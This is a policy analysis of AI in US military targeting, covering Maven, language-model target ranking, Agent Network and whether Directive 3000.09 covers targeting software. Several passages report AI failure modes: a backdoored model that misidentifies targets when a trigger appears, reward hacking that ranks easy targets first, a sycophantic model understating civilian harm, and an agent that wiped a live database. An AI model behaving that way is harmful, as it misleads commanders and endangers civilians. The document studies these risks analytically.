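Later algorithms improved, but they still fail when the scene in front of the sensor differs from the images they were trained on. In Ukraine, they made errors when there was snow or when Russian tanks had lost their turrets. An algorithm trained on sharp images may also do badly on blurry ones. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, notes that one algorithm could need 10,000 accurately labeled images, and that the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in the Ukraine war. Many algorithms give each label a confidence score, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a wrong label can get a high score. An analyst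 who checked only the low-scoring detections would therefore miss some errors.

An analyst who sees a box around a rock can reject it. But an object the algorithm misses gets no box, so someone has to be watching the video closely to find it. The more analysts rely on the boxes, the fewer of these misses they are likely to catch. Even when the algorithm correctly labels a truck, an analyst still has to determine whose it is.

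### Fusing the data

Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson. They include radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications. In Ukraine they also included public social media posts about explosions. The software matches reports that seem to concern the same place or object and shows the result on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for the same information.

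Intelligence and operations staff see the finished map, with a location, elevation and description for each item. They can open an item to see the reports behind it. The matching runs continuously, apparently without anyone approving each match, so people already do no more than monitor this step.

Planners have good reason to want a shared database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who still keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep using the old copy and bomb it. A single database removes that danger, but if an entry is out of date, every user gets the same mistake. On 28 February, US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran. Klare reports that US intelligence maps had not recorded the building's conversion from military use.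 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that staff may check less because they assume the system has already compared everything.

### Nominating and ranking targets

US Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, says it uses AI to generate "points of interest". In an NPR interview that Texas Public Radio carried, Manson explained the term as military speak for everything before a decision to target. The term implies that a person still makes that decision, but a point of interest can already include the location, elevation and description needed for a strike.

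Shanahan similarly distinguishes discovering a target from nominating it. AI may help with discovery or do it. Staff must then nominate the target. A human decides whether to strike, usually the three-star officer who commands the air, land or naval forces in the region. That officer relies on a team to explain why each target is on the list. Decisions on the most sensitive targets go to a four-star commander, the defense secretary or the White House.

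Accounts differ on how much of the target list language models write. An unnamed defense official, quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, described staff giving a model an existing list of possible targets and asking it to rank them by factors such as the mission's objectives and the position of aircraft, with people then reviewing the ranking. In Klare's account, the combined system can also generate the lists, sorted by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and ranked by strategic importance. A model that only ranks can rank a target wrongly or drop it, and one that generates lists could also add a target that nobody had proposed.

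Language models make different errors from image recognition systems. They can produce claims that appear in none of their sources, which engineers call hallucination. They also tend to agree with the person asking, so an officer who asks whether a building is a headquarters may get a yes too easily. Manson also cites research in which chatbots leaned toward escalation. Some Pentagon staff have tried to counter this by instructing the model to check its own answer for escalation. She heard one claim that such instructions limit the errors fairly well, but she thinks they need continual testing. One weakness of a self-check is that the same model produces both the answer and the check.

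These errors are also harder for a reviewer to see. An analyst can check a box labeled "tank" against the picture inside it, but an officer checking why a radar station ranks fourth would have to go back to the intelligence reports and repeat much of the ranking. GZERO Media (2026) recounts Manson's description of an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

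Shanahan worries less about language models that help write an order than about those that rank targets or develop plans. He would prefer a period of experiments first, and he is not convinced that the Pentagon evaluated the models independently before using them in combat. He said the companies themselves had warned that the models were not mature enough for some uses.

### Matching weapons to targets and drafting plans

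A Maven tool called Target Workbench helps staff pair each target with a weapon and decide the order of strikes. Stanley said the system also identifies the unit in the best position to attack and generates courses of action, including the route and the munitions. The planner selects one on the screen. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted four clicks in Stanley's demonstration and compared the program to software businesses use to manage customers.

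Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious about what AI can do when aircraft deliver the weapons. They divide the work into two parts:

- *Weaponeering* means choosing a weapon that will have the intended effect. Closing a building for a few days, ruining it for good and destroying its contents may each require a different weapon. They think AI is unlikely to do this reliably, or to plan the details of the mission, without experienced people. It can put the necessary information in front of those people faster.
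- *Allocation* means assigning the available aircraft, crews and weapons to all of the day's missions. They consider AI ideal for this, because delivery companies already solve a similar problem every day with well-tested algorithms.

Their caution is compatible with Stanley's account, because software can suggest a weapon for every target and still be wrong about some of them. Sound pairings then depend on a planner with the expertise to reject bad ones. Pairing weapons with targets is also easier for artillery than for air power. A planned air strike may need tankers, escorts and electronic warfare aircraft as well as a bomber, which is why the standard cycle for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI tool in Air Force service that manages the whole cycle.

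Once someone approves an artillery strike, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the unit. For aircraft, an older system turns the approved master plan into the formal daily order, with call signs, radio frequencies and refueling times. A mistake in this paperwork can still be dangerous, but no one decides at this stage whether to attack.

The use of AI to draft the plan is less settled. Army researchers are testing an assistant called COA-GPT ("COA" stands for course of action) in regular experiments with soldiers. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that one of the main difficulties is conveying a commander's intent to the machine. The researchers let leaders direct the software by drawing on a shared map, because typed instructions are too easily misunderstood.

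### Assessing the damage

After a strike, intelligence analysts study imagery and mission reports to decide whether the weapon hit its target and whether the target still works. Maven already supports this step, and according to Klare, it can review damage assessments and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. Analysts judge the results, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

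Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the best practice is to have a strike assessed by a unit other than the one that carried it out. Software that both proposes targets and helps assess the strikes could weaken that separation. If the database wrongly lists an apartment block as a command post, an assessment that starts from the same entry may record that a command post was destroyed. The analyst would need evidence from outside the system to discover the error.

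### The figures from the war with Iran

Officials have published several figures on the pace of the campaign, and people often repeat them as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Cameron Stanley, in a sworn declaration | Distinct targets struck, with over 2,000 munitions |
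| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Central Command, the White House and General Dan Caine | Targets struck |
| 5,000 a day, up from 1,000 | An intelligence official, through Manson | Targets that Maven can process |

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported the first figure on 5 March, by which time US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets. Of the four, Stanley's credits AI most directly. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, his declaration describes the military using AI to deliver those munitions. He did not explain what AI contributed to each attack.

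CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists "Targets Struck: 13,000+". Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same total two days later, and Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that he also put the number of air missions at about 10,000. Others soon reported the total as a number of strikes, as in IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026), and Feldstein referred to over 13,000 strikes "conducted with AI assistance". But the number of strikes can differ from the number of targets, since a strike can hit several targets and a target can be struck more than once. None of the officials who gave the total said that AI had helped with every target.

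The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 is the least reliable of these figures. GZERO Media gives it as the number of targets Maven could process in a day before and after language models were added. *Point, click, destroy* traces it to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the military, but describes the targets as identified *and* hit. The campaign's totals do not fit that description, because US forces struck about 340 targets a day on average and 1,000 on the first day. The 5,000 is better read as a capacity that US forces have not come close to using. By the same estimate, Maven could have processed the first day's 1,000 targets without language models. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI.

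Caine also said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic. The other roughly 9,000 were presumably deliberate targets, many of them in US files before the war. AI probably contributed most to finding the dynamic ones. It may also contribute more as a campaign goes on, because in Shanahan's experience commanders work through the deliberate list for about two weeks and then start asking for more targets.

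None of these numbers measures how often the targeting was right. Feldstein said he did not know the error rate in Iran, and that the military had either classified it or never calculated it. Shanahan wants any review of the war to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. Without that comparison, neither critics nor the Pentagon can show whether AI made the targeting more or less accurate.

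### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network, a more active kind of tool, on 25 June, the day Bloomberg reported the new doctrine. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say that the tool does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Stanley's office leads the work with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The main contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

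Agent Network differs from the list-ranking that the unnamed official described mainly because it needs no prompt. An officer using a chatbot decides what to ask and when, whereas Agent Network's agents monitor the feeds, flag what appears important and present options to the commander. The promise that the tool does not "select" targets seems to mean that the commander makes the choice, though only from the options the agents present.

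The Pentagon's announcement describes the tool's purpose but gives no test results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, the technology executive Vishal Sikka argues on theoretical grounds that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. That limit matters less for agents that can write out many intermediate steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. Old or missing intelligence is probably a greater danger to a targeting tool than limited computation.

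Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, has watched agents compress weeks of analysis into an afternoon, but he also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database. He worries that because agents carry out several tasks in a row, an early mistake can shape everything that follows before a person sees any of it. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices are starting to use agents, and that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge. The official had no direct connection with Agent Network, so the remark is better evidence about agents across the department than about this tool.

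### Where software already starts the work

Manson's reporting suggests that some of the shift described in the April doctrine began years ago. The people building Maven counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human. She told Hendrix that, with Maven's help, computers were replacing humans at three of those points and a human was becoming a supervisor at another. She did not name the points, and the count comes from her reporting in 2023 and 2024, before Maven included Claude. She said humans still made the final decision to strike.

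| Step | Who or what starts it now | What would change if AI initiated and a human monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Software, in the feeds that people have chosen | Software could also decide where to point the sensors |
| Fusing data | Software | Almost nothing |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Staff, often from a detection or a list that software produced | A target could join the list unless someone removed it |
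| Matching weapons and drafting plans | Staff, who ask for options and choose one | Software could prepare a strike before anyone asked for it |
| Approving the strike | A commander | The strike would go ahead unless someone stopped it |
| Sending the order | Software, after the approval | Little, provided that the approval still came first |
| Assessing damage | Analysts, with software that can produce a new target list | The next round of targeting could begin without a request |

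The change would be greatest at approval, and officials deny that their present tools work that way. A change at nomination deserves almost as much attention because it is more likely and harder to notice. At present, a detection that an analyst ignores should not become a target. Under monitoring, a proposal that an overworked analyst never opened would stay on the list and reach the commander looking like every other entry. The commander would still have to approve the strike, but might wrongly assume that someone had examined the target first.

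People still intervene at several stages of Maven, Manson told Hendrix, but in concept the whole sequence from detection to weapon pairing could eventually become automatic. Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary when Maven began, called this "autonomy at rest", in contrast to the "autonomy on the move" of drones and robots. Software already does much of the work before and after people intervene, so the Pentagon could get much closer to autonomy at rest just by removing approvals.

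## Deciding whether Directive 3000.09 covers a targeting system

The Pentagon could automate most of the work that leads up to a strike without having to comply with Directive 3000.09, because the directive governs weapon systems and officials can describe most targeting software as something else. If the directive covers a system, its designers must meet the human judgment standard, testers must try it in realistic conditions, and its screens must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The directive imposes none of these requirements on other software, although the law of war still governs any strike that the software helps to bring about.

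An official classifying a system has to ask whether it is a weapon system, whether it can select and engage a target without further operator input, and, where an operator did make a choice, whether that choice was specific enough to count as selecting the target. The classifications below use the January 2023 edition of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, because no later text is public.

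### What counts as a weapon system

The directive covers the design, development, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons require.

Seven things are outside it:

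- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). If "AI initiates actions" in the April doctrine means only that software may send such a drone to look at a truck, the directive does not limit that use, however independently the drone flies.

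Whether the directive covers targeting software depends on the last exclusion, paragraph 1.1.b(7), which exempts systems that are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has no equivalent exclusion. The addition gives an office that builds targeting software a specific paragraph to cite. It otherwise looks redundant, since a directive on weapon systems would not cover other systems anyway, and the drafters may only have wanted to be tidy.

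The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". NIST's *Weapons System*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, quotes the dictionary's definition: one or more weapons, combined with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery "required for self-sufficiency". A weapon system must therefore include a weapon, and other equipment is part of it only if the system could not work without it. The radar that guides a ship's interceptors would be part of a weapon system even though it is not itself a weapon, but the weather forecast the crew reads before firing probably would not.

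The officers who write joint doctrine cannot change this by relabeling the software, because doctrinal terms may not conflict with policy, according to an older edition of the Department of Defense dictionary. Policy writers have more freedom to define terms for their own purposes, so a new edition of the directive could explicitly include or exclude targeting software.

The directive's scope has two other limits. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover a CIA drone strike, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out. It also excludes early research. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 edition, told reporters when it came out that it did not cover science and technology work, a category Breaking Defense explained as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. A command could not use this exclusion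 to justify using an experimental weapon against a real enemy, because the directive defines "fielding" as putting a weapon system into operational use by any route, prototypes included.

### Who selects the target

Once something counts as a weapon system, its classification depends mainly on who or what selects the target. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" distinguish selection from detection. Software that draws a box around a truck and labels it has detected an object, but it selects a target only when it marks the truck for attack.

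Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a second program cannot fill the role. Adding a supervisor with a stop button does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, because operator-supervised systems are a subset of autonomous ones. They let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

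A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select, AI may find, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, prioritize the selected targets, determine when to fire, and steer the munition in its final approach.

The amount of AI in a weapon is therefore a poor guide to its category. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters, and Tan cites it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A newer drone with far better image recognition is semi-autonomous if it waits for a person to pick the target.

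The two main definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what it is *intended* to do, so some weapons meet both. Anduril, a defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and by Tan's account an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack. The Altius therefore seems to meet the first definition because of its hardware and the second because of its operating procedure.

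Under the directive, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes follows the rules for autonomous weapons. Scharre considers this clarification new in the 2023 edition, and cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, two air and missile defense systems, as examples of weapons whose modes differ in autonomy. But the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from senior review if the department intends to use it *only* as a semi-autonomous one. Software that can choose targets may therefore not trigger the review if nobody plans to switch that ability on. A commander who later wanted to switch it on would need specific approval, unless the new use fell under one of the directive's exemptions.

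### One tank, one formation or any tank

An operator can select several targets in a single decision if they form a "specific target group", which the directive defines as a discrete group of potential targets. Its examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. For example, an operator can select six particular tanks on a ridge road as a group. If the operator specifies only "any T-72 in this valley", the person or system that applies that description to the vehicles there selects the targets.

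Tan finds a gap in cases where a target group moves. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. He thinks it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the area the brigade assigned to the swarm.

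The answer should probably depend on how the drones recognize a tank. If a sensor has followed each vehicle since the formation broke up, the drones are still attacking what the operator chose. If they only look for nearby tanks of the right model, they are searching for a type, and a tank from another unit or a captured one in friendly hands would also match. The directive's definition does not spell this out, and a swarm that its designers classed as semi-autonomous could become an autonomous one mid-mission without any change to its software.

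### Four configurations

| Configuration | Who or what selects the target | Classification under the January 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets and a person orders an aircraft to strike | A person | The software is probably outside the directive. The aircraft's weapon depends on its own design |
| A munition homes on a target an operator chose | The operator | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
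| A munition searches an area for any vehicle of one type | The munition | Autonomous weapon system |
| Software nominates a target, assigns a drone and launches unless a person objects | The software | Autonomous weapon system, if the software and the drone together form one weapon system. This is disputed |

**Ranking software and a crewed aircraft.** *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a case very close to this one. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and requests options for striking it. When new intelligence shows the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer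 then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape.

The software has shaped almost everything those three people see, but no weapon is released until they decide. It is decision support, which paragraph 1.1.b(7), on the usual reading, excludes from the directive. The weapon is classified separately. The directive does not cover an unguided or laser-guided bomb dropped from the aircraft, but it does cover a missile that homes by itself.

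An official could argue that the ranking software is part of the missile's weapon system, since the directive lists cueing and prioritizing among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The software would then have to meet the directive's testing and interface requirements. But the system would still be semi-autonomous, so no senior official would have to approve the software.

**A homing munition.** Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. If a bus is also in view, the missile may hit it, but the weapon would still be semi-autonomous because the definition doesn't require the procedures to rule out such errors.

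Drones can also lose their radio link. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets when communications failed. The 2023 edition no longer states this rule. The outcome is probably the same, because a drone designed to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone, had no such mode. Tan reports that after losing the link they could pursue only a target that had already been selected.

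A munition that searches for any vehicle of one type is autonomous even if a commander has set the area, time limit and vehicle type, because the munition selects which vehicle to hit. If someone can watch and call off the attack, it is operator-supervised. If it sends back a picture and waits for a person to approve the attack, it is semi-autonomous.

The difference between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary homing missile can be small. If intelligence shows exactly one enemy radar in a valley and a commander sends a radar-seeking munition after it, the commander has chosen an individual target, and the munition is likely to find only that one. If the number of radars in the valley is unknown, the same munition selects the target itself. Its classification therefore depends on its design, its intended use, and whether the commander's information is still correct when the munition arrives.

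### When a drone launches unless someone objects

Suppose software detects a rocket launcher, adds it to the target list, assigns a nearby attack drone and gives the officer on watch 30 seconds to object. The officer is dealing with another alert and does not object in time, so the drone takes off and destroys the launcher.

On a plain reading, this is an autonomous weapon system. It selected and engaged a target with no intervention by an operator, and the definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. The system's ability to act alone does not depend on how attentive the officer is. An officer who studies the nomination carefully and lets it proceed might seem to have selected the target, but the system would have done the same if the officer had left the room.

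The more serious objection is that the software and the drone can be assessed separately. The software contains no weapon, so paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes it, and the drone attacks only the target assigned to it, much like a homing missile. A program office that bought them under separate contracts could conclude that it has bought a decision-support tool and a semi-autonomous drone.

That conclusion is flawed because judging the parts separately makes an armed drone neither semi-autonomous nor autonomous, even though it attacks targets that software chose. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. No person selected the targets here, so the drone cannot be semi-autonomous. It isn't autonomous by itself either, because it does not select targets. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this gap, since one of the directive's stated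 purposes is to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements.

A better answer is that the directive's rules for autonomous weapons also cover modifications to existing non-autonomous ones, and commanders need specific approval to modify a weapon to operate outside its approved category. Connecting a drone to software that chooses its targets and orders its launch looks like such a modification, even if the drone itself is unchanged.

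The system's classification still depends largely on what the launch commits the drone to do, and the directive does not define "engage". If the drone flies out, circles and waits for a person to confirm the target, the software has only started a flight and the system is semi-autonomous. If nothing after the launch requires a person, the launch is in effect the decision to attack. If the officer can object during a delay before launch but cannot recall the drone afterward, the system may be an autonomous weapon that does not qualify as operator-supervised, because that definition requires the ability to *terminate* an engagement.

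Of the four configurations, this is the closest to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though the doctrine's drafters may not have had armed drones in mind. Because of the resemblance, a command that wanted to build such a system would first have to decide how to classify it, and could make a reasonable case for whichever classification it preferred.

### The argument that the software is itself a weapon

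Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want to remove the ambiguity by treating the software as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* begins by noting that the directive's definition depends on the human's role in targeting, not on what the system is made of. Yet people read it as if it applied only to the object that explodes. Bondar and Mande argue that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike does what the definition describes, and that it will soon be able to do so with no operator in the loop.

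One proposal would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. The proposal also cites Trump's NSPM-11 as support, because the memorandum requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not only the munitions they direct.

They want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy now and to build software that can direct drones from any manufacturer. Their evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where they estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. They consider common software "the warfighting system" because no one could manage so many drones without it.

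The dictionary supports only part of their argument. The directive's definition begins with the words "a weapon system", and a weapon system must contain at least one weapon. Software on a server contains none, so it cannot be a weapon system by itself under the present text. But it can be part of one if the system needs it to be self-sufficient. A crewed bomber doesn't need Maven in that sense, because its crew could receive the same target by radio from a human planner. The drone in the launch-unless-stopped configuration may have no other source of targets and nothing else to order its takeoff. If so, the software and the drone form one weapon system, and the present text already gives the result Bondar and Mande want.

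Adding a manual mode should not let a manufacturer argue that the drone no longer needs the software, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes still counts as autonomous. Intermediate cases are harder, such as a shared network that feeds targets to dozens of weapons, any of which could operate without it. The dictionary's definition also includes personnel, so under a broad reading of "related", an entire headquarters could count as a weapon system. Only the phrase "required for self-sufficiency" prevents that reading, and the Pentagon wrote it for equipment and supplies, long before it had to consider software that commands other machines.

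A new definition would be clearer, but the one from CSIS should be narrower. Bondar and Mande say it would bring under the directive any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their own wording. Programs that schedule fuel for bombers or translate intercepted phone calls can contribute to a kill, but they don't select or engage targets. If the directive covered all such programs, reviewers would spend most of their time on software that poses little danger of an unintended attack. NSPM-11 doesn't support such broad coverage either, because a president can require all military AI to be controllable without classifying all of it as weapons.

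### The argument for separate rules

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways also think that current policy misses the software, but they read the directive as not covering decision-support systems at all. They argue that officials have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that a tool which only advises leaves human judgment intact. The danger they describe exists even when a person approves every strike, because the software has already shaped that person's choices.

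The failures Rosen and Anderson-Samways list would be easy to miss in a test of whether a weapon hits what an operator chose. If developers accidentally reward a model for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, it may learn to rank minor targets above important ones. A model that tends to please its users may understate the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies targets when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have seen these kinds of failures in experiments with advanced models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways think they could plausibly affect military systems.

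Their proposed rules suit systems that give advice better than munitions. For each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, the Pentagon would name one person in the chain of command as accountable. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review it as a "means or method of warfare", the term that triggers legal review of new weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add these rules to Directive 3000.09, so "separate" here means a separate category, not necessarily a separate document.

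Others also distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems for targeting. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, compared the two and examined the risks, law and policy responses for each. In his June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, from semi-autonomous weapons, or from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The letter has no legal force, but it suggests that Gallego regards these recommendations as a third category and expects the directive to address them.

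Separate rules would work better for software that only ranks targets. If it were classed as a weapon, the directive would cover it as a semi-autonomous system. The directive's central test is whether an operator selected the target, and the software would pass even if the operator chose from a list that was wrong. But separate rules could make matters worse for a system that launches by default, because its makers could claim that it belongs in the less strict category. The House proposal on AI decision support would avoid some of these arguments, but any new text should still specify that a system stops being decision support once an attack can proceed without a person's approval.

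### Refining the definitions

Tan would rather fix the existing policy than replace it. He wants the Pentagon to tighten its definition of a specific target group and to say where newer kinds of AI fit in its categories. For example, he finds it unclear where to place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". He also warns that contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the contract.

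The existing tests can handle more of this than Tan suggests, provided someone finds out what "execute" means for a given product. An agent that only proposes a strike to a commander is decision support, however sophisticated the steps leading to the proposal. If the agent goes on to release a weapon, the agent and the weapon together are autonomous. Tan is more convincing when he predicts that individual weapons will become parts of a larger network. Definitions written for one weapon at a time give poor guidance when the sensor, the software and the munition belong to three different programs and the connection between them changes from day to day.

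Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies any of these definitions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has considered. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a military service or agency asks.

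The 2023 edition added a requirement that an office document its reason for exempting an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon from senior review. Scharre compares this to a box on a form that forces officials to ask whether the weapon needs review. The requirement applies only to weapon systems, so if an office decides at the outset that its targeting software isn't part of one, the directive doesn't require it to record or explain that decision.

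## Approving an autonomous weapon under the human judgment standard

Directive 3000.09 sets two main requirements for an office that accepts that its system is an autonomous weapon. The design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must also approve the system before formal development and again before fielding. Neither requirement in the January 2023 edition, still the latest public one, rules out a weapon that starts an attack while a person only watches.

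### What the wording demands

Under the directive, weapon systems "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. Designers break this rule about equipment if they build a weapon that gives people no real opportunity to make decisions about the use of force, but not if an operator ignores that opportunity. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

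The Department of Defense requires the design to include, among other things, a display that operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. For example, a munition sent to search a valley for 20 minutes should not keep searching after that time or outside the valley without further input from the operator.

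The military service that owns the weapon must also certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment when using it, and must keep its training and doctrine up to date so that operators understand the weapon's limitations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs must publish joint doctrine for these weapons "in accordance with this directive", so the human judgment standard applies to the April targeting doctrine as well.

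The directive does not require a human in the loop, a minimum time for reviewing a target, or a person's approval of each strike. It also does not limit how many weapons one operator may watch. The same standard applies whether a system gives an officer five seconds to stop an attack or waits all day for approval.

### What makes a level of judgment "appropriate"

The US government explained the standard in August 2018, in a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes its central point, that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances, and between functions of a single weapon. For instance, a missile might steer without human input while a person still has to decide what it attacks.

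The paper also distinguishes judgment from manual control. One example is a system that takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, then hands control back to the pilot. The pilot loses manual control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot wanted. The example works less well for targeting, because every pilot wants to avoid a crash, but people can disagree about whether a particular truck is a lawful target.

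According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. People can make many of those decisions before launch. The directive's instructions to reviewers support this reading, since they place human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. For example, a ship's captain can exercise judgment by checking nearby air traffic before switching on an automatic defense against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

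The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says the human judgment standard reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make programmed targeting "decisions".

Relying on human judgment before launch is easiest to defend when little can change afterward. A captain may know nearly everything relevant about what will be in the sky for the next two minutes. But if a drone searches a road for hours, the facts the commander relied on at dawn may be wrong by noon because families fleeing the fighting are now driving on it. An official could conclude that such a weapon needs a person to look again before each strike. The word "appropriate" in the US policy allows that conclusion but does not require it.

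The wording has changed little since Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first edition in 2012. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The Pentagon made the update partly because it must reissue its directives within certain periods, a rule mentioned in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

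Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the drafters had cut "human" from "human operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The edit was less significant than it looked, because an operator still has to be a person.

### Whether a human has "always been in the loop"

The Pentagon official's June 2026 statement to NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" fits the directive's history as poorly as it fits the current text. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. The Washington Times (2024) also cited exceptions in practice: Navy ships whose weapons can detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without a human order.

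The same official made a narrower claim, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That could be true, depending on which decisions the department considers critical.

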